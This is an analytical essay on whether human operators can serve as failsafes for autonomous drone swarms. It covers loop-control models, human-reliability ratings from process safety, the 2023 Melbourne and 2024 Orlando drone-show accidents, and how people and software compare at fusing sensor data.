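# Human operators as a failsafe for autonomous swarms, and whether people or machines better integrate data, identify targets and predict human actions

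## Swarms, their operators and the argument for a human safeguard

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate mainly among themselves, using local sensing and communication. Engineers have proposed swarms for search and rescue, firefighting, environmental monitoring and military reconnaissance. Most of these plans include a human operator who directs or supervises the swarm. Writers on the subject often call the operator a failsafe, meaning a safeguard that brings a system to a safe state when another part fails. One reason they give is that people are better than machines at combining data from several sources, identifying targets and predicting what other people will do.

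### From local rules to group behaviour

*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the first survey of the field, distinguishes swarms from other multi-robot systems, in which the robots have explicit goals, form individual and group plans, and may take different roles. In a swarm, each robot follows a control law that depends only on its own state and its immediate surroundings, including neighbouring robots. No robot holds a description of what the group is supposed to do. The group's behaviour emerges from many small interactions, and a single robot could probably achieve little alone.

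A model of animal groups by the biologist Iain Couzin and colleagues, one of the survey's examples, shows how few rules this takes. Applied to robots, the model places each one at the centre of three nested zones. If a neighbour enters the inner zone (repulsion), the robot turns away. Otherwise it matches the heading of neighbours in the middle zone (orientation) and moves towards those in the outer zone (attraction). It applies these rules again after each step. Depending on the zones' radii, the group may mill about in a loose cluster, circle an empty centre, travel together in roughly one direction, or move in tight parallel formation. The group's behaviour also depends on the robots' starting positions, so an engineer who knows all the rules may still have to run the system to find out what it does.

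Other rules produce different behaviours. If each robot moves away from its neighbours and from obstacles, the group spreads out over an area, which is useful for a search. Losing a few members does little damage because the rest carry on under the same rules, and adding members requires no new plan. Kolling and colleagues count this robustness and ability to grow as the main attractions of swarms.

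In 2015 most swarms existed only in laboratories and simulations. In *A review of human swarm interaction*, Barca (2026) cites a more recent system in which one person supervised 174 ground and air vehicles, but finds that researchers still test most methods in simulation or on a handful of robots. Barca, who works at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, also notes that many researchers define a swarm as having no central control and no global knowledge, though an operator probably needs some of both.

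### Supervising instead of piloting

Flying an early drone took the stick-and-rudder skills of a pilot. Later the operator could click on a map and leave the flying to onboard software. With several vehicles the job changes again, as Cummings, How and colleagues, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, illustrate with a simulated system of their own. There the vehicles bid against one another for tasks, each bid reflecting how much the task would improve that vehicle's plan, and the highest bidder takes the task. Each vehicle then works out its own path. The person decides where the search should concentrate and which tasks belong in the plan at all. (By the stricter definition this is a close relative of a swarm, since the vehicles make explicit plans. Much of the evidence about swarm operators comes from such relatives.)

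A swarm in the strict sense is harder to command, because there may be no plan to edit. Barca describes four ways to direct one. The operator can select a ready-made behaviour, such as "spread out"; change a parameter, such as the width of one of Couzin's zones; alter the surroundings, usually by placing a virtual beacon that attracts or repels robots; or steer one or a few leaders and let the others follow. A parameter change affects the group only through the robots' interactions with each other and with the terrain, so the result can surprise the operator.

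Steane, Oakes and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, point out that an aerial swarm produces far more data than a single aircraft, in several forms (visual, infrared, audio) and from many angles at once. They warn that the load can tire operators and make them lose track of the situation. One remedy is to simplify the display. In an experiment they cite, 100 people compared two displays of a 50-drone swarm, and a heat map of density did better on usability and acceptance than a display with a dot for each drone. But the heat map hides individual drones, so an operator might not notice when one goes wrong.

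### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose a hiker is missing in a wooded valley and a rescue team sends up thirty drones with thermal cameras. The drones spread out by keeping their distance from each other and from the trees. When one detects something warm, its neighbours move closer to look from other angles. The operator sits in a vehicle at the mouth of the valley with a map and a radio, alongside the hiker's sister, who knows which hut the hiker was heading for. The team's mission goals are to find the hiker fast and to keep clear of the rescue helicopter. The drones' software contains neither goal, only rules for keeping apart and for responding to warmth.

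An operator *in the loop* must approve an action before it happens. A drone that has found a warm shape hovers until the operator confirms that it is a person, then descends to drop a radio. An operator *on the loop* watches and can intervene. The drone descends unprompted, but the operator can call it back. An operator *out of the loop* no longer follows or influences events, and the drones carry on regardless. This can happen when a ridge cuts the radio link or when the operator spends ten minutes talking to the helicopter crew.

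Authors draw these distinctions differently. Barca bases them on the operator's role, with "on the loop" meaning supervising and "in the loop" meaning taking an active part in low-level decisions. On that usage, an operator who takes manual control of one drone is in the loop even while the other twenty-nine act without human approval. For judging a safeguard, it is more useful to ask what happens if the operator does nothing. With an operator in the loop, the action does not go ahead without approval, whereas with an operator on the loop it goes ahead unless the operator intervenes.

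The same person can hold both positions at once. In the system that Cummings and colleagues built, a vehicle could not release a weapon until the operator had verified the target as hostile and approved the release, but the vehicles scheduled their own refuelling. Operators also move between positions during a mission. Steane and colleagues consider this useful but caution that a long spell on the loop raises the risk of slipping out of it. That can happen without anyone deciding it, while the operator is still at the screen.

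### Fitts's list

The question of which jobs to give to people and which to machines is older than drones. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published a report on air traffic control for the US National Research Council, which listed what people and machines each did better. Engineers still argue about the list. Fitts and his colleagues judged that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, computing, and doing many things at once. Later writers nicknamed such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better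 at, machines are better at".

The three abilities that writers now credit to swarm operators seem to come from the first column. Identifying a target is largely perceiving patterns, combining scattered reports takes recall and inductive reasoning, and predicting what a person will do next takes judgement. But keeping up with thirty drones means doing many things at once, which Fitts and his colleagues listed in the second column as something machines do better. They were also careful to compare people with the machines of their own time, and some of the entries, such as long-term storage, plainly no longer hold.

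Cummings and colleagues divide the work along similar lines. The operator uses judgement and field experience to recognise patterns and set new goals, while the software solves in seconds allocation problems that would take a person minutes or hours. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, a thesis from the same MIT laboratory, gives a somewhat different reason for keeping a person involved. Hart argues that optimisation software is brittle because it accounts only for the quantifiable variables that its designers coded. This reason applies whether people or machines are better at perception and memory. The drones in the valley could identify people perfectly and still fly into the helicopter's path because they had no information about the helicopter.

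### Where the claim comes from

A review by Steane and colleagues, who worked at the engineering company Thales in Britain, discusses both the failsafe role and the three abilities. They searched three databases for research on people working with drone swarms, found 143 articles and kept 55, which they sorted into five themes: interaction strategies, interface design, management, operator monitoring and trust. They wanted to map the research and look for design guidance, but found very little guidance. They did not pool results or compare people's scores with machines' scores. The claims about the failsafe role and the three abilities are background remarks in a passage on the operator's role, each with one citation.

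The review first remarks that operators are "often viewed as a failsafe" to keep the swarm's behaviour in line with mission objectives. It cites *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control* (Crandall, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), which presents a computer simulation of a honeybee-like swarm and a preliminary design for its controls. No human operators took part, and the researchers left user studies for later. The citation is partly fair, because the researchers write that interaction with a person is necessary to align a swarm with its mission. But "failsafe" is the review's word, and the review omits their warning, on the next page, that an operator with central authority over a swarm becomes a potential single point of failure.

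The second remark is that people are often more effective than unmanned vehicles at integrating data from multiple sources, correctly identifying targets of interest and predicting future human actions. For this the review cites *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013), which it lists under Cummings's name. The paper reports an experiment on attention in which volunteers spent four hours supervising simulated vehicles that needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The researchers recorded how quickly the volunteers reacted and how much their attention wandered. On average, they were distracted almost half the time. MIT News explained the motive for the study with the example of Predator drone crews, whose shifts can last up to 12 hours and consist mostly of watching and waiting.

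The abstract does not compare people and vehicles at any of the three tasks. The article may do so in passing, perhaps in its introduction, but such a remark would be a view the researchers held before the experiment, not a result of it. Another possible source is a 2010 work by Cummings and colleagues, which the review's closing discussion cites for the operator's pivotal role in mission success, but the reference list has no entry for it.

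Three years later, Barca repeats the failsafe claim in firmer terms, in a paragraph that draws on Steane and colleagues. The earlier review reports a common view that operators "ensure" alignment, while Barca says they can be viewed as a failsafe to "guarantee" it. Neither review tests whether they do. Barca leaves out the comparison of people and machines at the three tasks and gives other reasons for having an operator, including high-level reasoning in unstructured environments and taking responsibility for high-risk decisions.

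Some of those grounds go back at least to Kolling and colleagues, who wrote that an operator could make up for shortcomings in the software, pass on changes in the mission's goals, and supply "out of band" information, meaning relevant knowledge that the swarm's sensors and messages cannot provide. The sister's knowledge of the hut is an example. The case for an operator could therefore hold even if the three-task comparison were false. The comparison may still be true, but the citations behind it offer little support, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

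### The argument, premise by premise

None of these authors sets the whole argument out. Assembled from its parts, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A swarm can depart from its mission goals while it is working.
2. People are better than machines at integrating data, identifying targets and predicting human actions.
3. An operator will notice the departure in time to act on it.
4. The operator can correct the departure without doing more harm than it would have done.
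5. Therefore the operator should be the final check on the swarm.

The first premise is the easiest to accept. Suppose a herd of deer is resting on the north slope of the valley. One drone detects warmth, its neighbours close in and detect more, and before long a third of the swarm is hovering over the deer. Every robot has followed its rules correctly, but the rules don't mention a hiker, so the robots have nothing to check the result against.

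Premise 2 is easy to overstate. Steane and colleagues say "often", but people who use the argument tend to leave that word out. The comparison also depends on which machine is meant and what information each side receives. When an operator looks at a heat map, for example, software has already integrated the output of thirty cameras and discarded most of it. People may also be better than machines at one of the three tasks and worse at another.

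Premise 3 concerns time and attention, so skill at the three tasks does not settle it. An operator who can instantly tell a deer from a hiker still has to look. A request for approval prompts an operator in the loop to do so, but an operator on the loop has to notice unprompted that a patch of the map has grown too dense, before the hiker gets too cold.

The fourth premise allows that the operator may be wrong. An operator convinced that the hiker headed for the hut might send half the drones there and leave unsearched the stream bed where the hiker is lying with a broken ankle. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall treat this as the central design problem: human input that guides a swarm towards its mission can also inhibit behaviour worth keeping.

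Premises 3 and 4 limit how much premise 2 can help. If an operator notices half of all departures in time and corrects four-fifths of those, the check works in 40 percent of cases (0.5 × 0.8). Better target identification might improve the second figure, but even perfect correction would raise the total only to 50 percent. The gain must also be weighed against the times the operator interfered when the swarm was doing well.

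Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion goes slightly beyond them. They support having an operator as a check, but making the operator the *final* check also requires showing that nothing else does that job better. A software boundary around the helicopter's airspace would keep working without the operator, though it protects only against a danger that somebody foresaw. The operator would still have a role if premise 2 were false. Even if software beat people at all three tasks, the sister's knowledge of the hut would still have to reach the drones somehow, and in this valley it reaches them through the person with the radio.

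## What an operator must do to be a failsafe

Engineers use "fail-safe" more narrowly than writers on swarms do, to describe how a whole system behaves when part of it breaks. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2017), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines a fail-safe system as one that can reach or stay in a safe state when something fails. An older entry, Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), notes that engineers should define the safe conditions for each application.

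The classic way to get this behaviour is to make the unpowered state the safe one. *Fail-safe Systems*, from the engineering society IEEE, calls this the de-energise-to-safe principle. For example, an electromagnet might hold a gas valve open against a spring. If the power fails, the spring closes the valve without anyone having to notice the failure.

An operator in the loop resembles that valve, because no drone descends if the person at the mouth of the valley falls asleep. With an operator on the loop, the drones descend even if the operator is asleep, and nothing visible on the hillside shows that the safeguard is gone. An operator on the loop does not make the system fail-safe in the strict sense, because the operator is one more part that can fail.

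An operator may also have other roles that are easy to confuse with being a failsafe. A backup does the work of a part that has broken, as when a second operator takes over the console or a spare drone fills a gap in the search line. A supervisor directs drones that are working properly, such as by sending more of them to the stream bed. A person may also only be answerable for the outcome, without having had the power to change it. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, raises the question of whether control is meaningful if someone supervises a drone fleet but cannot intervene in real time.

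Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, wants the human in a human–machine team to be failsafe, moral compass and overseer at once, according to Big Think's *Former Pentagon Official Has an Idea*. *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* discusses one of his models, in which a weapon can engage targets on its own but operators must authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting their own side. Guarding against that one known error is a much narrower job than catching any departure from the mission goals.

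### Six conditions

Chemical plants have long relied on people to stop accidents, and safety engineers have methods for deciding how much to rely on them. *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (2009), from INERIS, the French national institute for industrial risks, first requires that the person be independent of whatever caused the accident, able to do the job in the conditions the accident creates, and able to finish it well before the accident runs its course. Someone who fails any of these tests does not count as a safeguard. For someone who passes, the analyst looks for weaknesses in each part of the job: detection, diagnosis and action.

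Designers of autonomous machines have less guidance. IEEE (2024) has a standard for designing fail-safe mechanisms in them, but *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists a companion standard, on intervening when such a machine behaves anomalously, as forthcoming. Adapting the French method to a swarm gives six conditions: independence from the fault, detection, correct diagnosis, enough time, authority, and a safe state to return to. Authority here means both permission to intervene and commands that the drones obey. A swarm operator cannot take authority or the safe state for granted, as a plant worker closing a valve by hand usually can.

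An accident at a drone show in Melbourne in July 2023 tested most of these conditions. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed it second by second in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025; RPA means remotely piloted aircraft). Each of the 500 drones followed its own timed waypoints, without coordinating with the others or having sensors to avoid them. But a pilot and copilot had to deal with the whole fleet if something went wrong, much as a swarm operator would.

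Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, the control computer showed 45 drones with errors, and over the next half-minute another 78 were out of position. The pilot detected the problem, both on the screen and in the sky, but failed to diagnose it. The wind had exceeded the drones' limit of 15.6 knots (29 km/h). The computer displayed the wind speed, but the pilot did not know about that display and the software gave no alert. The fleet then set off automatically towards the show area, where the wind was more than twice the limit.

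Thirty-two seconds later the pilot ordered the drones to hold position, but the order reached none of them because the pilot had not selected any to receive it. A second attempt five seconds later succeeded. Within about a minute, the computer lost contact with almost 400 drones, most of which came down in the harbour. In total, 427 of the 500 drones ended up in the water.

Before the launch, the client wanted a decision by 18:15, and the operating company's senior managers had come to watch. The pilot remarked that the crew had measured the wind only at ground level, but nobody took another reading, and the pilot told the client that the show could go ahead. The ATSB judged that the pilot was probably under pressure to fly, and such pressure may make it hard for an operator to use a stop button even when it works.

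An operator who sees a swarm only through the swarm's own messages can be misled by its errors. At a drone show in Orlando in December 2024, the system showed the pilot "green" when the countdown started, yet the drones did not rise uniformly, according to WDBO's *NTSB report reveals what led to Lake Eola drone show mishap*. If the drones over the valley miscalculate their positions, the map will show them in the wrong places too, and the operator will need an independent source, such as the helicopter crew, to find out.

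INERIS also applies the independence test to people's mistakes. If an operator falls ill and a tank overflows as a result, planners cannot count on the same operator to stop the overflow. Noticing one's own slip while working does not count as a separate safeguard either. By this standard, an operator who is steering a swarm is not a failsafe against their own steering errors.

An operator's response time includes the wait before anyone looks. INERIS gives the example of a watchman who makes a round every two hours. A fire may burn for two hours before the watchman finds it, and raising the alarm and starting the pumps add to the delay. The wait is harder to shorten with a large swarm. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, accepts that safety-critical functions may need a human point of assurance but warns that maintaining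 one across many machines in real time will be particularly challenging.

INERIS also rates human safeguards numerically. The best rating, confidence level 2, is for a person who fails less than once in 100 occasions, which cuts the risk by a factor of 100. Level 1 cuts it by a factor of 10, and level 0 counts as no reduction. Everyone starts at level 2 and loses one or two levels for a weakness in detection, diagnosis or action. An operator who must pick out a warning from several other signals loses one level. If the diagnosis is also somewhat difficult, the rating drops to level 0.

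According to typical failure rates that INERIS quotes from an industrial standard, trained, unstressed people fail between once in 100 times and once in 10,000, people responding to an alarm fail once in ten, and people acting under stress fail at least half the time. Even the figure for alarms may be optimistic. Logerot's *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* (an IPL is an independent protection layer) questions whether plants do enough to ensure the 90 percent success rate they claim. A successful response requires a working instrument, an alarm that nobody has disabled, and an operator who knows what to do.

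Logerot adds that sometimes two operators must both respond correctly. If each does so 90 percent of the time, independently of the other, both do so only 81 percent of the time. If either response were enough, at least one would be correct 99 percent of the time. Adding a second operator can therefore weaken or strengthen a safeguard, depending on the design. The hardware can also fail. In example calculations in *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, it does so 2.4 to 4.5 percent of the time, so even a perfect operator could not make the whole safeguard 99 percent reliable.

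### A safe state in the air

Irwin Law's legal dictionary entry *Fail-safe* gives the example of a self-driving car that can stop at the side of the road if it cannot find another safe response. A drone has nowhere comparable to stop, and if it loses power it falls. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) therefore proposes four escalating emergency responses for a single drone. The drone hovers if it temporarily loses an outside service, and returns to base if it permanently loses communication but can still navigate. If it cannot navigate but can still control its path, it makes an emergency landing. As a last resort, it stops its engines and opens a parachute.

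Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues (2018) argue in *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* that a runaway drone's flight should end at once, because the drone can travel a long way before it crashes. They describe one whose software kept it flying although its operator could not control it.

Whether a response is safe depends on the fault and on what is below the drones. Holding position failed in Melbourne because the wind was too strong, and most of the drones fell into water. In Orlando, a drone hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US accident investigator. At the Vivid Sydney festival in 2026, a witness in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* described drones smashing onto a wharf within metres of people. The operator may know that there is a crowd below when the drones have no data on it.

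Hovering also uses up the battery. The Melbourne model could hover for about 26 minutes at most, so holding position gives someone only a limited time to decide what to do next.

Responses that may be sensible for one drone can cause further problems in a group. When the control computer lost contact with the Melbourne fleet, many drones were holding position, some were trying to return to the launch area, and others were landing where they were. Drones doing all three in the same airspace can collide. Calling a swarm home could also fail, because thirty drones converging on one landing area while still following their rule to keep apart may push each other away from it.

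A safe state protects people from the swarm, but it does not help people who need the swarm to succeed. The missing hiker is not safe if the drones stop searching. When a third of the drones gather over resting deer, halting them only slows the search. Somebody has to redirect them, which is a supervisor's job. Much of what writers on swarms call a failsafe for mission goals is this kind of redirection.

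### Steering without becoming the weak point

The paper behind the failsafe claim is mainly about redirecting the swarm. Crandall and colleagues have the operator align the swarm with the mission's objectives, especially when these change midway, and supply out-of-band information, like the sister's knowledge of the hut. The operator also helps when the swarm's settings do not suit its environment, or when it has lost too many robots to form an accurate picture of that environment.

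Their simulation shows where such help might be useful. It has 100 bee-like robots choose a new home. They start at a central hub and explore at random. A robot that finds a possible site flies back and "dances" to advertise it, dancing longer for a better site. Robots that encounter a dancer go to assess the site themselves, so better sites attract more visitors. When a robot meets enough others at one site, it returns to the hub and signals that it is time to leave. The robots commit to the site once all those around them are giving the same signal.

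The researchers ran the simulation 30 times in each of ten environments, with sites of varying quality, obstacles, rough ground and traps. In eight environments, an average of 58.0 to 99.5 percent of the robots committed to the best site. In the other two, environments 6 and 10, most chose a worse site (70.2 and 68.0 percent) and few reached the best one (8.8 and 3.3 percent). Both had an adequate site near the hub, while the best sites were further away, near traps and obstacles. Presumably the robots found the nearer site early and recruited others to it before many had seen anything better.

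These two failures would be hard for an operator to detect because the robots followed their rules and reached agreement, as they do when they choose well. Only someone who already knew of a better site would have reason to object. The traps caught about 22 percent of the robots on average across the ten environments, and they leave clearer evidence. Crandall and colleagues propose that the hub should alert the operator when many robots that left in one direction fail to return.

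No operator took part in the simulation, so it shows the room for improvement but not how much of it a person could achieve. The researchers also point out that better settings or a larger swarm might solve some of the problems without an operator.

They are equally concerned about the harm an operator could do. A swarm can lose any one of its robots and carry on, so it has no *single point of failure*, a part whose failure brings down the whole system. Giving one operator command of every robot creates one. The researchers consider central control particularly risky when the operator has limited or incorrect information, or when the mission is too complex for one person to follow. Too much central control could also make the swarm more vulnerable to cyber-attacks, since an intruder at the console could command every robot.

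They recommend *shared control*, in which the swarm treats the operator's input as additional information and combines it with what the robots have found. In their example, the operator has learned that the hub will soon be in danger, but the robots cannot yet sense the threat. The operator tells them to find a new home and places a virtual beacon to draw them away from the threatened area. If the beacon is too strong, the robots search only around it and probably settle on a poor site nearby, missing the best safe one. If it is too weak, the robots may choose an attractive site that is still inside the danger area.

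The preliminary design limits the operator's influence by giving robots some chance of ignoring a beacon, making beacons expire, and making the operator wait before placing another. A distracted or absent operator therefore cannot leave the robots stuck permanently, and if the operator is mistaken, some robots may still find a better site by themselves.

Crandall and colleagues do not know how much operator influence is best. They drew three hypothetical curves relating the operator's influence to the swarm's fault tolerance. On the most favourable curve, the operator can have moderate influence with little loss of tolerance. On another, every gain in influence brings an equal loss of tolerance, and on the third, even slight influence greatly reduces tolerance. Two years later, Ashcraft and colleagues could still define influence only by comparison. By their definition, one way of controlling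 a swarm gives more influence than another if it lets the operator dictate more of what the robots do. Without a unit of influence, nobody can yet plot such a curve for swarms in general.

Shared control also conflicts with the failsafe role. Letting robots ignore an operator helps when the operator is wrong about a nest site, but not when the operator orders them to clear the airspace for a helicopter. One solution would be for the drones to always obey an order to enter a safe state, but weigh any other instruction against their own information. This would limit the harm a mistaken operator could do, although an unnecessary halt can also ruin a mission.

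### Missions saved and missions lost

A calculation with invented figures shows how the conditions combine. Suppose the operator has a 0.7 chance of noticing that a mission is going wrong. Having noticed, the operator has a 0.9 chance of diagnosing the problem correctly, then a 0.8 chance of acting in time, and finally a 0.95 chance that the drones obey. The chance that all four steps succeed is

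0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48

The operator therefore catches about 48 percent of departures, even though the weakest step works 70 percent of the time. If 50 missions in 1,000 go wrong, the operator saves about 24 of them.

The operator can also do harm in the other 950 missions. If the operator wrongly intervenes in 5 percent of them and ruins half of those, the number lost is again about 24 (950 × 0.05 × 0.5). Overall, the operator makes almost no difference to the number of successful missions.

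The balance depends heavily on how often the swarm goes wrong by itself:

| Departures per 1,000 missions | Missions saved | Missions ruined | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | −20 |
| 50 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 100 | 48 | 23 | +25 |
| 200 | 96 | 20 | +76 |

In general, the operator increases the number of successes if *dc* > (1 − *d*)*wr*, where *d* is the share of missions that go wrong, *c* the chance that the operator catches a departure, *w* the chance of a wrong intervention in a sound mission, and *r* the chance that such an intervention ruins it. With the figures above, the operator breaks even when just under 5 percent of missions go wrong. An operator who helps with an unreliable swarm may therefore do more harm than good once engineers improve the swarm, even if the operator's performance hasn't declined.

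By the same calculation, starting from 50 departures in 1,000 missions, halving the rate of wrong interventions would save about twelve more missions. Perfect noticing would save about ten, and perfect diagnosis fewer than three.

On the INERIS scale, a safeguard that fails 52 percent of the time has a confidence level of 0. To reach level 1, the whole chain would have to work more than 90 percent of the time. If all four steps were equally reliable, each would have to succeed more than about 97.4 percent of the time.

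These sums give every mission equal weight, which is often wrong. If a departure could kill someone and an unnecessary intervention would only waste a flight, the operator may be worth having well below the break-even point. The sums also use fixed values for the four chances, although the event that causes a departure can make the later steps harder. The Melbourne pilot lost contact with most of the fleet about a minute after the trouble became serious, so a 0.95 chance of being obeyed, measured on a calm day, would have been far too high.

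Estimates of human reliability are uncertain even in industries that have studied it for decades. INERIS describes a 1985 exercise in which fifteen teams of experts from eleven countries estimated the probability of human failure in the same sequence of events at a nuclear site. The exercise revealed several problems, including how much these estimates depend on expert judgement.

A swarm operator who is better than a machine at integrating data, identifying targets or predicting human actions would mainly affect two of the numbers. That skill could raise the 0.9 for diagnosis, where there is little to gain, and reduce the 5 percent of wrong interventions, where there is more. An operator who can tell that the warm shapes on the north slope are deer is also less likely to call the drones away from a hiker.

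## Whether people or machines integrate data better

"Integrating data" can refer to at least three tasks. Suppose two drones each report a warm shape near a stream. The swarm has to link each report to the right object, since the drones may have found one hiker or two deer. If there is one object, the swarm has to merge two slightly different positions into a single estimate. Someone then has to judge what the result means. A lone shape lying still beside a stream suggests something different from five shapes moving uphill together.

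Engineers often sort these jobs using a model that the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US defence research group, drew up in the 1980s. Level 0 is processing raw signals. Level 1 is estimating what and where each object is, which includes both linking and merging. Level 2 is working out how the objects relate to each other and to their surroundings, and level 3 is predicting what will happen next.

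The claim that people integrate data better than machines does not reflect these distinctions. It is mostly wrong about merging and linking, where software has a large advantage as long as the error stated for each report is accurate. At level 2, people can have an advantage, but mainly because they have information the swarm lacks. The evidence that people are especially good at combining what they know is much weaker.

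### Merging measurements

Say that one drone puts the warm shape 10 metres from the stream and the other puts it 15 metres away. The first drone's readings have a variance of 4 and the second's a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared error, so the first drone is typically wrong by about 2 metres and the second by about 1. The standard way to merge the readings is inverse-variance weighting, in which each reading counts in proportion to one divided by its variance:

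estimate = (10/4 + 15/1) / (1/4 + 1/1) = 17.5 / 1.25 = 14 metres

variance = 1 / (1/4 + 1/1) = 0.8

The merged estimate has a variance of 0.8, so it is more precise than either reading. A plain average would give 12.5 metres with a variance of 1.25, which is less precise than the second drone's reading alone. No weighted average has a lower variance than the merged estimate, provided that the drones' errors are independent and their stated variances are correct.

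Swarms often break the first condition. Suppose the second drone sends its reading to the first drone directly and also through a third drone. If the first drone's software treats the two copies as separate measurements, the weights add up to 1/4 + 1 + 1 = 2.25. The estimate becomes 14.4 metres and its stated variance falls to about 0.44. The real variance is about 0.84, slightly higher than before, because the second drone's reading now has too much weight. With thirty copies, the stated variance would imply a typical error of 18 centimetres, but the real one would still be about a metre.

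Errors can become related in ways other than relaying. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), which describes drones tracking objects at sea, also lists shared starting assumptions, overlapping observations and common models of how things move. If all thirty drones in the valley carry the same faulty terrain map, their reports may agree closely but all be wrong.

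The robots can't solve the problem by not sharing data, either. In an example from *Decentralized State Estimation* (2023), one robot can measure its own position, but a second can measure only its position relative to the first, so the second robot needs the first one's data to work out where it is.

### Guarding against double counting

A common remedy is *covariance intersection*, which *Decentralized State Estimation* credits to Julier and Uhlmann in 1997. It merges two estimates without any knowledge of how their errors are related. If the estimates are x₁ and x₂, with variances P₁ and P₂, the merged estimate x and its variance P are:

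1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × (ω x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) x₂/P₂)

The two weights, ω and 1 − ω, are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so a repeated report cannot create false precision. If both inputs are copies of the 15-metre reading with a variance of 1, then 1/P = ω + (1 − ω) = 1, and the variance stays at 1 however often the reading is repeated.

Covariance intersection produces cautious estimates. With ω set to one half, the original readings of 10 and 15 metres again give 14 metres, but with a variance of 1.6 instead of 0.8, which is worse than the second drone's reading alone. If the software chooses ω to minimise the variance, it puts all the weight on the second drone and discards the first. For a single number, the merged variance can never be lower than that of the best individual report. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) illustrates this with two estimates that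 each have a variance of 1. If their errors were independent, the merged variance would be one half, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1.

Covariance intersection improves the estimate more when the reports have different strengths. Suppose one drone estimates a shape's north–south position well (variance 1) and its east–west position badly (variance 9), while another drone does the reverse. With equal weights, the combined estimate has a variance of 1.8 in both directions. If the drones' errors were known to be independent, the reports could be combined to give a variance of 0.9.

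The method can also dilute information that only one robot has, as *Multi-robot Learning-based Informative Path Planning Using Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process Kalman Filter* (2026) points out for robots that map an area while only intermittently in contact. Suppose one drone has flown over the stream bed and knows the ground temperature there with a variance of 1, while its neighbour has only a rough guess with a variance of 100. An equal-weight merger gives a variance of 1.98, which loses about half of what the first drone learned. In the paper's setting, choosing the best ω each time performed about as well as fixing it at one half.

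Engineers have tried to recover some of the lost precision. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) presents a less cautious method that beat covariance intersection in simulations of robots measuring their positions relative to each other. It is simpler for robots to send each other only what is new in each measurement instead of their whole merged estimate, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends doing so where possible.

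Covariance intersection mathematically guarantees that the stated variance is never smaller than the true one. *Resilient and consistent multirobot cooperative localization with covariance intersection* (2021) explains that this guarantee holds only if every input is already *consistent*, meaning that it does not understate its own uncertainty. A drone with a cracked lens that reports a position 100 metres off, with a stated variance of 1, breaks this condition. A false signal from someone trying to mislead the swarm also breaks it.

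Software can catch some of these cases. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* advises comparing the actual errors with those that the stated variances predict, and treating a persistent mismatch as a sign that something is wrong. The readings of 10 and 15 metres would already be worth checking, because two such drones should disagree by 5 metres or more only about once in 40 times if the stated variances are right. The check cannot show which drone is at fault or detect a fault that all the drones share.

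### Linking reports to objects

Merging reports helps only if they describe the same object. If two drones each report ten warm shapes, there are more than 3.6 million ways to pair them one to one. Standard algorithms find the best overall match in a fraction of a second, while a person with two lists of coordinates would struggle. The drones in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* use a *gate*, a test that lets the software merge two reports only if they plausibly belong to the same object.

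Double counting can also cause errors at this step by making an estimate seem more certain than it is. Suppose a gate is meant to wrongly reject one true match in 20. If thirty copies of one reading have shrunk the existing estimate's stated variance, and a fresh reading with a variance of 1 arrives, the gate will be too narrow and will reject about one true match in six. Each wrong rejection can add a nonexistent second hiker to the map.

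Software has usually done all of this before an operator looks at the map, so comparing people and machines at level 1 matters little in practice for a swarm of any size, except when the software has made a mistake that a person might spot.

### How well people combine evidence

People can be very good at merging measurements from their own senses. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) cite a 2002 experiment by two of their team, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks. Four volunteers judged the height of a raised bar, about 55 millimetres tall, by sight, by touch between finger and thumb, or by both. The bar was simulated, so the experimenters could make the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 millimetres and could add visual noise to make the image less reliable.

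They first tested each sense alone. The volunteers could reliably detect height differences of about 8.5 percent by touch. They could detect differences of 4 percent by sight when the image was clear, but the differences had to be 20 percent when it was noisiest. Inverse-variance weighting predicts from these results that people using both senses should give sight about 82 percent of the weight with the clear image and about 15 percent with the noisiest one. The volunteers' judgements followed the predictions closely, and were more precise with both senses than with either alone. The volunteers adjusted the weights within one second, without feedback.

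This is impressive, but it is a poor model of an operator's job. The near-optimal results came from sights and touches that coincided in space, as Gepshtein and colleagues note. An operator has a map, some video and a voice on the radio, and no bodily sense of how reliable any of them is. When the experimenters questioned the volunteers afterwards, none had noticed that the seen and felt heights sometimes conflicted. They had blended the two, as the formula does, which counts against the idea that people are quick to notice a faulty source.

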